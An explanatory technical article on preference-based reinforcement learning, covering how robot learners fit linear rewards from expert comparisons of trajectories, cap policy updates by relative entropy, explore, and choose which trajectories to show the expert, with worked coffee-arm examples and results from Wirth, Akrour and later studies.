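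The thesis tests this on human judgments from chess. Annotators had marked positions in published games with symbols for how good they were for each side. Wirth derived preferences between positions from the same game and compared them with the hand-tuned evaluation function of a chess program. The two agreed on 61 to 69 per cent of pairs with neighbouring symbols, depending on the symbols, and on 83 per cent of pairs from opposite ends of the scale. If the disagreements are errors, they are more common when positions are closer in value, as the sigmoid assumes. A sigmoid fitted to these rates would separate the neighbouring pairs by about 0.4 to 0.8 and the extreme pairs by about 1.6, whereas the support vector machine's loss would penalise any lead below 1 in both cases.

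In tournaments of 200 games per pairing, a program that learned with the sigmoid was substantially stronger than one that learned with the support vector machine's loss, though still weaker than the hand-tuned program. Wirth then removed every preference that disagreed with the hand-tuned function. After that, learning with either loss produced a program as good as the hand-tuned one, even from a tenth of the data. He concludes that the main obstacle was noise, not missing information. But he filtered with the function that the learner was supposed to recover, so the result cannot show that the removed preferences were mistakes. Some annotators may have evaluated those positions more accurately than the function did.

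The chess program had only 16 weights to fit to a very large number of preferences, so conflicts were unavoidable. A robot learner often has hundreds of features but only a few dozen answers. If the difference vectors are linearly independent, for any set of answers, right or wrong, some choice of weights fits them all. An expert's mistake then doesn't contradict the other answers, and it becomes part of the learned reward.

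### A tenth of a second or two minutes

The Bayesian version has no simple formula for its solution, so Wirth and colleagues used elliptical slice sampling, which draws many sets of weights and draws the more probable ones more often. They discarded the first 100,000 samples, kept the next 100,000, and used either the most likely sample or the average. Because the reward is linear in the weights, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the rewards.

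Sampling took 80 to 90 seconds per round on a small grid world and 100 to 150 seconds on the other tasks, while the linear programme took less than 0.1 seconds. The linear programme also has no steepness or prior variance to tune.

The linear programme learned best on the grid world. On the bicycle-balancing task, it and the average of the samples did best, with nearly equal results. On the pendulum task, the linear programme was the fastest to reach a plateau that all the methods struggled to get past, but the most likely sample then improved faster, and the average did worst. Wirth and colleagues ran only the linear programme on the acrobot because they did not have time for the sampling. The results are medians over 20 trials, or 10 for the acrobot.

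The method performs well here even though it gets the two-answer example wrong. That example is probably an unusually bad case for it, since there are only two features and the first difference is much larger than the second. With 25 to 700 features, different answers more often depend on different weights, so the method gains less by violating one. The simulated expert also never made mistakes in these experiments, and Wirth and colleagues left noisy answers for future work. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about noisy answers, where a Bayesian method should help most.

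The samples also show how uncertain the learner still is about each weight, which the linear programme can't do. This can help the learner choose its next query.

### Which step earned the preference?

The expert judges whole runs, but the policy update works best with a reward for each step. Working out which steps deserve the credit for a win is called the temporal credit assignment problem. A linear reward gives an immediate answer, because the score of a run is a sum over its steps:

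$$w^\top\psi(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t\, w^\top\phi(s_t)$$

The weights fitted to whole runs can therefore also score a single state, as $r(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$. But the learner assigns credit to features rather than to individual moments. When A beats E, it gives smoothness a higher weight and rewards every smooth step alike, apart from discounting. The expert may have cared only about one jerk, when the cup was next to the person's face, but the learner can't represent this unless it has a feature for smoothness near the person.

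Splitting the score this way also assumes that the value of a step depends only on the current state (the Markov property). Suppose the expert accepts one pass over the laptop but not a second. If the state doesn't record whether the arm has already made a pass, no reward for single states can express her preference. Wirth and colleagues warn in their survey that the assumption easily fails when the expert knows more about the situation than the state includes.

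The early work on robot swarms avoided the problem by scoring only whole runs. Akrour and colleagues described each run by the fraction of time the robot spent in each kind of situation, and fitted weights to those fractions. The survey points out that these fractions depend on the length of the run, so they don't translate directly into rewards for single steps. If all runs have the same length, the translation is easy, since each fraction is a count divided by that length. Without rewards for single steps, the learner has to search by trying complete policies, which is partly why the maze task needed 70 runs per demonstration.

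Bewley and colleagues use a cruder method that doesn't need a linear reward. They first estimate a total score for each run from the comparisons, then spread it evenly over the run's steps. The reward for a kind of situation is the average of these shares over all the steps spent in it. Suppose two runs have ten steps each. The first has a score of 10, with eight steps away from the laptop and two near it. The second has a score of 0, with three steps away and seven near. The reward per step is then $8/11$, or about 0.73, away from the laptop and $2/9$, or about 0.22, near it. Adding up these rewards gives the runs scores of 6.3 and 3.7, so the first still ranks higher but the gap is smaller. Bewley and a co-author had earlier found this method more robust than several more sophisticated ones.

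### Many rewards fit, and the chosen one drifts

Many reward functions can fit an expert's answers, even when the answers are perfectly consistent. Ng and Russell call the corresponding problem in inverse reinforcement learning degeneracy. In the extreme case, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is compatible with any demonstration. Strict preferences between runs of equal length rule out this constant reward, but many others still fit.

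In the pendulum task, the learner had 700 features and 41 answers from the expert. The answers can constrain at most 41 independent combinations of the weights, which leaves at least 659 unconstrained. The ranking support vector machine sets these to zero. The linear programme's total does not depend on them, so the software may return any values within the bounds. The Bayesian method keeps their prior, with an average of zero and the original uncertainty.

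This matters less than it might seem, because the learner needs a good policy, not the true weights. *APRIL* describes an accurate estimate of the return as only a means to that end. In the coffee example, any weights that fit the first two answers rank C above the other four trajectories. One reason is that C differs from D by (2, −3), just as A differs from B, so the expert's first answer also settled how C compares with D, though she never compared them.

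The gap between the learned smoothness weight of 0.3 and the true weight of 0.5 can still matter later. Suppose the arm finds a slower and much smoother run, F, with progress 3 and smoothness 7. F's true reward is 6.5 and C's is 6, but F's learned reward is 5.1 and C's is 5.6, so the learner would prefer C, the worse run. How well a reward fits the old comparisons is therefore an imperfect guide to how good the resulting policy will be. Wirth and colleagues note in their survey that the relationship between the two is unclear in general, because the policy also depends on what the environment allows.

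The learned reward also changes as answers arrive. In the example, the smoothness weight went from −1 to 0.3 after one query, although the expert's preferences had not changed. Akrour and colleagues observed in 2011 that the weight of a situation can rise and then fall again. When a robot has just learned to leave its starting corner of a maze, it may get credit for reaching the middle, but once some runs reach the goal, stopping in the middle suggests a poor run. A newer policy therefore isn't necessarily better than an older one under the current estimate, so the version in the thesis rescores all its earlier policies after each refit.

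### Choosing the features is also work

All of these methods need someone to supply features before the first query. If the designer leaves out the distance to the person, a linear reward can't account for it, however many comparisons the expert makes. Good features express much of what the designer already knows about the task, and the expert's query count doesn't include the work of choosing them.

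Wirth and colleagues reduced the need for such knowledge by using generic features. In the grid world, they gave each of the 25 squares its own weight, which can represent any reward that depends only on the square. In the continuous tasks, they used radial basis functions. Each of these features measures how close the current state is to one of several hundred states that the learner has visited, and its value falls off smoothly with distance. The reward is still linear in the features, but as a function of the state it can have peaks and valleys almost anywhere. They still had to tune the number of features and how quickly each one falls off, which they did once per task.

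Akrour and colleagues built their features from the robot's own log. The robot stores a combination of sensor and motor readings as a new kind of situation whenever it differs from all the stored ones by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$. Runs recorded earlier get a value of zero for the new feature. No one has to tell the robot what a wall is, but the expert has to choose $\varepsilon$, and the number of features grows very quickly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. They had also considered using the parameters of the robot's neural-network controller as features, but this worked poorly because a tiny change in one parameter can turn the robot left instead of right at an obstacle and lead to a completely different run.

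Automatic features can leave out the very situation that should be rewarded. In *APRIL*'s version of the task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, each run ended as soon as the car reached the top, so the top never appeared in the description of any run. The weights could not reward being there and could only penalise all the other situations. Akrour and colleagues blame this lack of expert features for inverse reinforcement learning's difficulty with the task, where it needed seven rounds on average, compared with two on a cancer-treatment task.

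Generic features also tend to need more answers, because there are more weights to fit. In Wirth's chess experiments, the 16-feature program combined many details of a position into a few totals that chess programmers had designed. A second program learned a separate weight for each detail. The 16-feature program played better and improved little after the first quarter of the data, while the second was still improving when the data ran out. The hand-chosen features greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed, but only because chess programmers had already decided which details to combine. Neural networks can also learn the features from comparisons, but this takes many more comparisons.

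## How does the policy improve between queries?

After refitting the reward, the learner looks for a policy that earns more of it. Wirth and colleagues update the policy once per round, by a limited amount, using actor-critic relative entropy policy search. The critic estimates how good each action is, and the actor, which is the policy, shifts towards the better actions. The algorithm caps how far the policy can move in each update, as measured by relative entropy.

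### Estimating what an action is worth

The learner stores each step of every run as a transition $(s, a, s')$, which records the state, the action and the next state. After each refit, it recomputes the reward of every stored transition as $r(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$.

An action can look good now and cause trouble later. Moving straight ahead gains progress, for example, but may bring the cup over the laptop. The learner therefore estimates the action value $Q(s,a)$, the discounted sum of learned rewards it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Action values should be consistent from one step to the next:

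$$Q(s,a)\approx r(s)+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

Here $a'$ is the action the policy takes in $s'$. Least-squares temporal difference learning assumes that $Q$ is a weighted sum of features, $Q(s,a)=\varphi(s,a)^\top\theta$, and finds $\theta$ from all the transitions at once by solving a set of linear equations:

$$\Big(\sum_i \varphi(s_i,a_i)\big(\varphi(s_i,a_i)-\gamma\,\varphi(s_i',a_i')\big)^\top\Big)\,\theta=\sum_i \varphi(s_i,a_i)\,r(s_i)$$

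The learner draws $a_i'$ from the current policy instead of reusing the next action from the original run, because an older policy may have chosen that action. This doesn't require a new run. A single draw gives a poor estimate, so in the thesis Wirth copies each transition four times and draws separately for each copy. For a fixed set of transitions, a new answer from the expert changes only the right-hand side of the equation, and a new policy changes only the actions $a_i'$.

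### Shifting probability towards better actions

Let $q(s,a)$ be how often the old policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$, and $p(s,a)$ the same for the new policy. The learner solves

$$\max_p \sum_{s,a} p(s,a)\,Q(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} p(s,a)\log\frac{p(s,a)}{q(s,a)}\le\varepsilon,\quad \sum_{s} p(s)\,\phi(s)=\hat\phi,\quad \sum_{s,a}p(s,a)=1$$

The first constraint caps the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two policies behave identically and grows as they differ more. The second constraint keeps the average state features at their recorded value $\hat\phi$. Without it, the learner could raise the total simply by assuming that the arm is usually in favourable states.

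To solve this, the learner attaches a multiplier $\eta$ to the cap and multipliers $v$ to the state features. Setting the derivative with respect to $p(s,a)$ to zero gives

$$\log\frac{p(s,a)}{q(s,a)}=\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\eta}+\text{constant},\qquad V(s)=v^\top\phi(s)$$

so the new probability is proportional to the old one times $\exp\big((Q-V)/\eta\big)$. The designer chooses $\varepsilon$, and the learner then computes $\eta$ and $v$ by minimising a function of these two alone. A tighter cap leads to a larger $\eta$ and a gentler shift.

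Suppose the coffee arm is close to the laptop and has three possible actions. $V$ is the same for all three, so it cancels out.

| Action | $Q$ | Old probability | New, $\eta=2$ | New, $\eta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing wide | 2 | 20% | 33% | 73% |
| Go straight | 1 | 50% | 49% | 25% |
| Stop | 0 | 30% | 18% | 2% |
| Divergence from the old policy | | | 0.06 | 0.72 |

Wirth tried caps between 0.1 and 0.5. If every state were like this one, a cap of 0.3 would give an $\eta$ of about 0.87, and the arm would swing wide about half the time.

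These probabilities apply only to the states and actions on record, and the arm will also meet new states. The last step therefore fits a new policy $\tilde\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_i \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s_i,a_i)-V(s_i)}{\eta}\Big)\log\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$$

Each recorded action becomes an example to imitate, and better actions get larger weights. $V$ acts as a baseline for the state, so a mediocre action doesn't get a large weight just because the arm was in a good position. In the thesis, Wirth also corrects the weights because older policies took some actions more often than the current one would. For continuous tasks, the policy is a Gaussian process, which predicts an action and a range of variation around it from the recorded actions in similar states. The learner samples the actions for its next runs from this distribution.

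### Why cap the change?

The cap on each update keeps the policy near the behaviour from which the reward was learned. A reward fitted to slow, careful runs may be badly wrong about fast ones, and an unlimited update would exploit the error before the expert had seen the result. The policy can still move a long way over many updates, but the expert answers a query after each one.

The cap also keeps the runs varied. After two updates with the values in the table and $\eta=0.5$, the arm swings wide 96 per cent of the time, and two runs of ten such decisions each make exactly the same choices 41 per cent of the time. With $\eta=2$, this happens less than once in a thousand. An expert can't tell the learner anything useful by comparing identical runs, so Wirth and colleagues rely on the policy losing its randomness slowly to keep the queries informative. They prefer a cap to simpler methods,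 such as taking a random action a fixed share of the time, because those control the trade-off only indirectly and are harder to tune.

The best cap depends on the task. Wirth found that results on the pendulum improved as $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.1 to 0.2 and were clearly worse at 0.4. A value of about 0.3 worked best in the grid world, while the choice made little difference on the bicycle and the acrobot. If the cap is too tight, the new runs resemble the old ones and the expert's answers barely change the reward.

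The thesis version rescores its earlier policies after each refit and starts the update from the best one, which may not be the latest. In the grid world, the learner went back an average of 2.6 policies with a cap of 0.1 and 4.4 with a cap of 0.5. Its apparent tolerance for large updates may therefore come partly from its ability to undo them.

### Learning from runs the expert never saw

By the end of the pendulum task, the learner has about 24,000 transitions, of which at most about 2,600 come from runs the expert has seen. If the learner used only those runs, the expert would have to compare many more of them to cover the same range of actions and outcomes. Reusing the other transitions takes less of the expert's time but more computing time and more runs of the robot.

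The acrobot results are consistent with this. After 15 rounds, the median policy from Wirth and colleagues' method took about 211 steps to reach the goal, compared with 385 for every-visit preference Monte Carlo, which turns comparisons directly into preferences between actions. But the two methods also represent the policy differently, and Wirth attributes part of the improvement to the Gaussian process.

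More runs can't correct a wrong reward if the expert doesn't see them. If the learned reward wrongly penalizes smooth movement, another thousand runs will only make the learner's movements jerkier.

### Searching over whole controllers

Akrour and colleagues improved their policies without using action values. In their 2011 maze task, they randomly varied the controllers, a simple form of evolution. *APRIL* also searches over complete controllers, each a small neural network with 37 weights in the hill-climbing car task and 397 in the cancer treatment task.

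The learner searches over the network's weights because any list of weights is a controller the robot can run. But the weights had worked poorly as features for the learned score, so the learner scores each controller by its behaviour, described as the share of time spent in each kind of situation. The learned score measures how desirable a behaviour is, but it doesn't identify the weights that would produce it. Finding them directly would require inverting the robot's interaction with its environment, which the paper describes as notoriously difficult. The learner therefore has to propose weights, run the controller and score the resulting behaviour. Chance also affects the outcome, so in the cancer task the learner averaged each candidate's score over 11 runs.

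Actor-critic search can use the rewards for single steps to identify which actions to make more likely, whereas a search over controllers gets one score for a whole run, which doesn't show which weight to change.

Akrour and colleagues also tested CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary algorithm, and plotted its performance against the number of trajectories shown to the expert. *APRIL* needed to show the expert about 15 trajectories to match inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert's demonstration. CMA-ES did not catch up during the experiment. With default settings and 37 weights, it tries 14 candidates per generation, so 15 trajectories are barely enough for one generation. Evolutionary search is practical here only if the learner evaluates most candidates with the learned score instead of showing them to the expert.

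### What a dynamics model adds

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. The learner can use an accurate model, such as a good simulator, to test policies without moving the robot. Programming by feedback, the greedy method from 2014, relies on such a model. Wirth and colleagues wanted a method that didn't need one, because accurate models are often unavailable and hard to learn.

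In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) learned the dynamics model from data. Their method, MoP-RL, simulates many sequences of actions, keeps those with the highest learned reward, and samples new sequences around them. The expert compares simulated trajectories from this search, so the robot never has to execute a bad trajectory to get feedback on it. In a simple maze with 60 queries, MoP-RL reached the goal every time after 30 training runs. PEBBLE, a neural-network method without a dynamics model, needed 200 to do the same.

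But MoP-RL had first used 1,000 runs to learn the dynamics, while PEBBLE had used 150 for initial exploration. For one user, the totals are 1,030 runs for MoP-RL and 350 for PEBBLE. Liu and colleagues point out that the same dynamics model can serve many users. If PEBBLE can also reuse its initial exploration, the totals are equal at five users, and MoP-RL needs fewer runs for six or more. An error-free program answered all the queries, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can judge imagined trajectories reliably.

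*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate preparation phase. Its learner starts with no data and learns the dynamics and the reward together while it acts and receives answers.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, object to MoP-RL's repeated cycle of planning, asking and refitting because it keeps the user waiting. Their learner builds a simulator from old recordings of a driving task. A person then drives in it for a few minutes, crashes included, and compares clips from those drives. In tests with real users, this way of generating clips greatly reduced computing time during training compared with other ways, and sometimes improved the driving. However, the person now has to be able to drive the simulated car as well as judge its driving. The simulator for the harder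 version of the task took 42 hours to train on a computing cluster.

Small errors in a learned model also accumulate, because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state. In *Q-Learning With World Models*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026) warn that these errors can bias a policy trained directly on imagined runs, especially in long or visually complex tasks. They train the policy and its action values only on real transitions and use the model just to look ahead when choosing an action. Their learner receives ordinary rewards. The problem could be worse with a learned reward, because the search may find sequences where both the reward model and the model of the environment are wrong.

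### Is random exploration enough?

Wirth and colleagues concluded in 2016 that a learner doesn't need to explore on purpose. They argued that random variation in the policy is enough if the learner can control how greedy each update is. Their main evidence was the grid-world comparison with programming by feedback, which does explore on purpose but also differs from the four-step cycle in many other ways.

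Wirth's thesis contains a more direct test. It adds a bonus to the learned reward of a state in proportion to the uncertainty about that reward:

$$U(s)=\bar w^\top\phi(s)+c\,\sigma(s)$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average of the sampled weights, $\sigma(s)$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the samples, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. With $c=0$, the learner explores only at random. In the grid world, the bonus sped up learning and helped the weakest quarter of trials, some of which otherwise settled on a poor policy. On the pendulum, it made learning only slightly faster. Both with and without the bonus, the learner chose its queries partly to reduce uncertainty.

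*UBP2* provides a broader test on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, again with a simulated expert. The learner trains several copies of each model and uses disagreement among the copies as a measure of uncertainty. It then plans actions that it expects to yield either a high reward or new information about the reward, the dynamics or the long-term value. Averaged over all of training, its success rate was 76.1 per cent, against 62.6 per cent for a version without the bonuses for new information.

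But that version also lacked *UBP2*'s rule for choosing queries. With the bonuses but not the rule, the average was 69.3, so the bonuses alone account for about half of the gain. They raised the success rate for opening a drawer from 43.7 to 68.2 per cent, but lowered the rate for unlocking a door from 85.2 to 76.0 per cent. These figures come from as few as five trials per task, and some are very uncertain.

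The bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the kind Wirth tested, contributed least. The method averaged 75.5 per cent without it and 69.8 per cent without the bonus for uncertain dynamics. In these tasks, exploring the arm's dynamics apparently mattered more than exploring the expert's preferences. Neither version caps the change in the policy as Wirth and colleagues do, so the comparison tests random exploration in general, not their way of controlling it.

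Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, do use such a cap, on long tasks where rewards are rare. They needed a second step that pulls the policy towards trajectories the annotator preferred, because the learner otherwise spends most of its time near the start. They also doubt that bonuses for reward uncertainty are enough to reach distant states. Their method also uses the environment's own rewards, so their results are weaker evidence about learning from comparisons alone. Overall, the evidence supports the 2016 claim for tasks where small random changes soon produce better behaviour, but not for tasks where they rarely do.

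Researchers who train language models on human comparisons face the same question. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) calls reliance on the policy's randomness "passive exploration" and favours bonuses for uncertain responses, which come with guarantees on the number of samples needed. But a bonus can conflict with a limit on divergence. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that some existing bonuses push the policy back towards the fixed model it started from, and so towards responses it already gives often. The cap in the four-step cycle is less likely to have this effect, because it limits change from a recent policy, which is updated as the learner improves.

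## Which trajectories should the expert be shown?

Better exploration gives the learner more varied runs to choose from, but the learner still needs a rule for deciding which pair to ask about next. Wirth and colleagues point out in their survey that this choice involves its own trade-off between exploration and exploitation, because the learner gets feedback only on the pairs it asks about. It can ask about a run that is probably very good, or about one that will teach it more about the expert's preferences.

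### Five selection rules

All five rules use the learner's beliefs about the reward weights. $\mathbb{E}_w$ denotes an average over the possible weights in proportion to their probability given the answers so far. One of the two trajectories is the best so far, $\tau^*$, so the learner only chooses the other, $\tau$.

The 2016 version of the four-step cycle asks about the run with the highest expected learned reward:

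$$\arg\max_\tau\ \mathbb{E}_w\big[w^\top\psi(\tau)\big]$$

Query by disagreement ignores how good the run is and looks for the answer that the learner is least able to predict:

$$\arg\min_\tau\ \big|P(\tau\succ\tau^*)-\tfrac12\big|$$

Here $P(\tau\succ\tau^*)$ is the total probability of the weights under which $\tau$ scores higher than $\tau^*$. If this probability is 1/2, either answer from the expert counts against weights that hold half of the total probability.

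Expected utility of selection is the average score of the winner, whichever run that turns out to be:

$$\arg\max_\tau\ \mathbb{E}_w\big[\max\big(w^\top\psi(\tau),\,w^\top\psi(\tau^*)\big)\big]$$

Akrour and colleagues took this rule from research on recommendation systems, where a customer picks from several suggestions. Subtracting the expected score of $\tau^*$, which is the same for every candidate, leaves the average amount by which the new run would improve on the old one. Researchers in Bayesian optimisation call this amount the expected improvement. Wirth's thesis uses the same name for a different quantity, the highest expected learned reward.

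Expected belief change measures how far the answer would move the learner's beliefs. If $p$ is the current distribution over weights, and $p_{\tau\succ\tau^*}$ and $p_{\tau\prec\tau^*}$ are the distributions after a win and a loss for $\tau$, the rule is

$$\arg\max_\tau\ P(\tau\succ\tau^*)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_{\tau\succ\tau^*}\big)+P(\tau\prec\tau^*)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_{\tau\prec\tau^*}\big)$$

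where KL is the relative entropy that also caps the policy update. Wilson and colleagues, who proposed the rule in 2012, used a distance between policies instead.

Information gain is the expected fall in the entropy $H$ of the learner's beliefs, in bits. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, write it in a form that the learner can compute from samples of the weights:

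$$H(w)-\mathbb{E}_I\big[H(w\mid I)\big]=\sum_{I}\mathbb{E}_w\Big[p(I\mid w)\log_2\frac{p(I\mid w)}{\mathbb{E}_{w'}\,p(I\mid w')}\Big]$$

The sum runs over the two possible answers $I$. The gain is large when different weights confidently predict different answers. It is small when the two runs score about the same under all plausible weights, since the expert's answer would then be mostly random.

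### One example, three candidates

Suppose the coffee arm's best run is A again, with progress 4 and smoothness 1. The learner considers two weightings equally likely: (1, 0), where only progress matters, and (0, 1), where only smoothness matters. It has three new candidates, F, G and H (this F is not the run from the earlier example). For the last two columns of the table, the learner updates its beliefs with the Bradley–Terry sigmoid, with a steepness of 1. The other columns assume the expert makes no mistakes.

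| Candidate | Expected learned reward | Probability of beating A | Expected utility of selection | Expected belief change | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (0, 6) | 3 | 50% | 5 | 2.3 bits | 0.91 bits |
| G (5, 3) | 4 | 100% | 4 | 0.01 bits | 0.03 bits |
| H (0, 2) | 1 | 50% | 3 | 1.0 bits | 0.47 bits |

Under the first rule, the learner asks the expert to compare G with A, even though both weightings already rank G higher. The query raises the average score of the best run from 2.5 to 4, but the learner could have adopted G without asking. Such a query is useful mainly as a check in case both weightings are wrong. This can happen. In the earlier example, the learner rated run E best, but E lost.

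Under expected utility of selection, the learner asks about F. A wins with a score of 4 if only progress matters, and F wins with 6 if only smoothness matters, so the winner scores 5 on average. The learner can also infer from the answer which weighting is right. If A wins, it knows that G is better still, because G makes more progress. After one query about F, the learner therefore knows of a run that scores either 5 or 6. After one query about G, it would have a run that scores 4 on average and still not know which weighting is right.

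Disagreement scores F and H equally because each wins under exactly one weighting, even though H would be a poor find, worth at most 2. The two rules based on beliefs rank F higher, but for a different reason. If only smoothness matters, F beats A by 5 points and H beats A by only 1, so the expert is less likely to pick the wrong run by mistake when comparing F with A.

### How APRIL makes the calculation possible

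Averaging over two weightings is easy, but infinitely many are possible for a robot with hundreds of features. Akrour and colleagues needed a score they could compute quickly for each controller they tried.

A candidate trajectory divides the version space, the set of weight vectors that fit all the answers so far, into a part where it beats $\tau^*$ and a part where it loses. *APRIL* approximates the average weight vector of each part by solving the ranking support vector machine with one imagined answer added to the real ones. Adding "the candidate wins" gives $w^+$, and adding "the candidate loses" gives $w^-$.

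The two parts may differ greatly in size, so the learner also has to estimate how probable each one is. It uses the inverse of $L$, the minimum value that the support vector machine reaches. If an imagined answer is hard to reconcile with the real ones, the solution needs larger weights, $L$ rises, and the answer counts for less. For a policy $\pi$, the approximate score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{1}{L(w^+)}\,w^{+\top}\psi(\tau)+\frac{1}{L(w^-)}\,w^{-\top}\psi(\tau^*)\Big]$$

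In the earlier coffee example, suppose the expert has so far said only that A beats B, and the learner is considering E. The solution in which E beats A is (0, −1), with $L=0.5$, and the solution in which E loses to A is (2, 1), with $L=2.5$. The inverses are 2 and 0.4, which give probabilities of 83 and 17 per cent. The true shares of the version space, measured by angle, are 81 and 19 per cent. The formula as a whole is less accurate than this close match suggests, because $w^-$ is more than twice as long as $w^+$, which offsets part of the difference.

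The approximation also removes the need for a separate novelty bonus. A support vector machine fitted only to past answers gives zero weight to any situation that no judged run has visited, so the robot has no reason to look for new ones. But $w^+$ must also satisfy the constraint that the candidate wins, which it can do by giving positive weight to new situations in that candidate's run.

Akrour and colleagues tested the approximation on an artificial problem with no robot. In each of 101 runs, they drew a random true weight vector and 1,000 random candidates, in 10, 20, 50 or 100 dimensions. The learner repeatedly chose a candidate, a simulated expert compared it with the best one so far, and the researchers recorded the true score of the winner. They compared the approximation with a more direct estimate of expected utility from 10,000 sampled weight vectors, a random choice, and a rule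 that always took the remaining candidate with the largest single feature value.

The approximation stayed close to the direct estimate, but both became less accurate as the number of dimensions grew. The direct estimate did so because 10,000 samples cover a large space thinly. The largest-value rule did surprisingly well in the first few rounds in low dimensions but worse in high ones, and random choice caught up as dimensions were added. Careful selection may therefore help less for robot learners with hundreds of features, although real behaviours are less evenly spread than random points. In the car and cancer tasks, Akrour and colleagues compared *APRIL* with inverse reinforcement learning and CMA-ES but not with a simpler selection rule, so those results don't show how much *APRIL*'s selection rule contributed.

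### The rules compared on four tasks

Wirth compared all of these rules except information gain, using the later version of the four-step cycle, which can pair $\tau^*$ with any run on record. Wirth ran 30 trials of each rule on each of four tasks, with a simulated expert.

Expected utility and expected belief change depend on the learner's beliefs after each possible answer. Drawing new samples for both answers to 400 possible queries would have taken about a day per round, so Wirth instead reweighted the 150,000 samples already drawn. Reweighting is fast, but it is inaccurate when an answer would change the beliefs a lot, so the estimates are probably least reliable for the most informative queries.

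On the bicycle task, the choice of rule made almost no difference, and five queries were usually enough to reach a good policy. Wilson and colleagues had found the same on a very similar task. On the acrobot, up to a dozen queries were enough. Disagreement and expected utility ended slightly behind the other two rules, but Wirth did not consider the difference significant.

The rules differed more on the other two tasks. In the grid world, expected utility and expected belief change clearly outperformed the rest, though the weakest quarter of trials with expected utility had trouble converging. On the pendulum, all four rules soon reached a plateau at a return of about −2,000, but only disagreement and expected belief change got past it quickly. Good pendulum runs pass through states that a poor policy never reaches, so the learner can easily settle on a reward that is correct only for what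 it has seen so far.

Expected belief change was the only rule in the leading group on both tasks, and Wirth recommends it for that reason. The highest expected learned reward, which the 2016 version used, was in the weaker group on both. The recommendation is based on only two tasks and an expert who made no mistakes. It also applies to a learner that always includes $\tau^*$ in the query, which limits how far any rule can lead the learner from good behaviour.

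### When a more accurate reward doesn't help

Disagreement, belief change and information gain are all criteria for reducing the learner's uncertainty about the reward. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) object in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that many different weights lead to the same behaviour. A feature that affects only a few trajectories contributes as much to the entropy as one that affects them all, so a learner that maximises information gain may use queries on a weight that has little effect on behaviour.

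An earlier rule by Wilde and colleagues targets the learner's behaviour directly. It selects two probable weightings for which acting on the wrong one would lose a lot of reward, and the expert compares the best trajectory for each. In the example above, these are G for (1, 0) and F for (0, 1). Mistaking one weighting for the other would lose 5 points in one case and 3 in the other. Comparing F with G identifies the weighting, and the winner is worth 5.5 on average, more than the winner of any query that includes A. But the rule needs the best trajectory for every weighting it considers, and finding each one may require solving a reinforcement learning problem.

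Ellis and colleagues let the designer choose a measure $f$ of how closely two rewards agree, for example on how they rank a set of trajectories. The learner then asks the question $Q$ after which the rewards it still considers plausible should agree most:

$$\arg\max_Q\ \mathbb{E}_{I}\,\mathbb{E}_{w,w'\mid Q,I}\big[f(R_w,R_{w'})\big]$$

Once all plausible reward functions rank the trajectories the same way, more questions gain nothing by this measure, even if the weights are still uncertain. Information gain is the special case where $f$ is the log probability of the weights.

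In one experiment, Ellis and colleagues had simulated users compare trajectories for one robot arm, then checked whether the learned reward suited a different arm, which had to bring a spoon to an unknown position. All three versions of the new rule did better than information gain over 100 trials. The researchers also tested two of the versions on text, and both did better than information gain when the learner moved from comments in an online forum on veterinary questions to one on philosophy. The scoring somewhat favours the new versions, because it used the same three measures they were designed to maximise. It also measured how closely rewards agreed, not how well a policy trained on them performed.

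In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained policies and investigated why elaborate selection rules often do little better than picking queries at random. They argue that the chosen queries tend to be about behaviour the current policy no longer produces. A question about an early, clumsy run may improve the reward estimate overall, but it won't help a policy that has stopped moving that way.

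They demonstrated this with a point crossing a plane from (1, 1) to (10, 10), moving at most one unit along each axis per step. The simulated expert answered eight queries about five-step segments, preferring segments closer to the goal. The learner was PEBBLE, the neural-network method that the MoP-RL study also used for comparison. One version picked segments at random from all its past runs, another picked those on which its reward networks disagreed most, and a third picked only recent segments. The first two often asked about places that the current policy hardly ever visited. The third learned much better, although its learned reward differed from the true one. That reward discouraged detours more strictly and so guided the policy more directly.

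An error bound gives some support for concentrating on recent behaviour. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error of the learned reward over the states and actions that the policy visits in the long run, and $\alpha$ the error made in estimating action values from that reward. The average error in the action values, compared with the true ones, is then at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the reward error can grow a hundredfold, though errors in places the policy never visits don't count toward the bound. But the bound only concerns how well the learner evaluates its current policy. To improve that policy, the learner also has to judge actions it rarely takes.

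The remedy is to choose queries at random from the most recent trajectories (the last ten on most tasks). Hu and colleagues also trained more often on recent steps and cut each judged pair into many shorter ones. With 100 queries on a walking task, the full method reached an average return of 803, compared with 389 for PEBBLE and 949 for a learner given the true reward. With 1,000 queries on a four-legged robot task, the returns were 670, 491 and 925 respectively. On a door-unlocking task, the full method succeeded 80 per cent of the time and PEBBLE 74 per cent, but results varied so much across the five trials that this difference means little.

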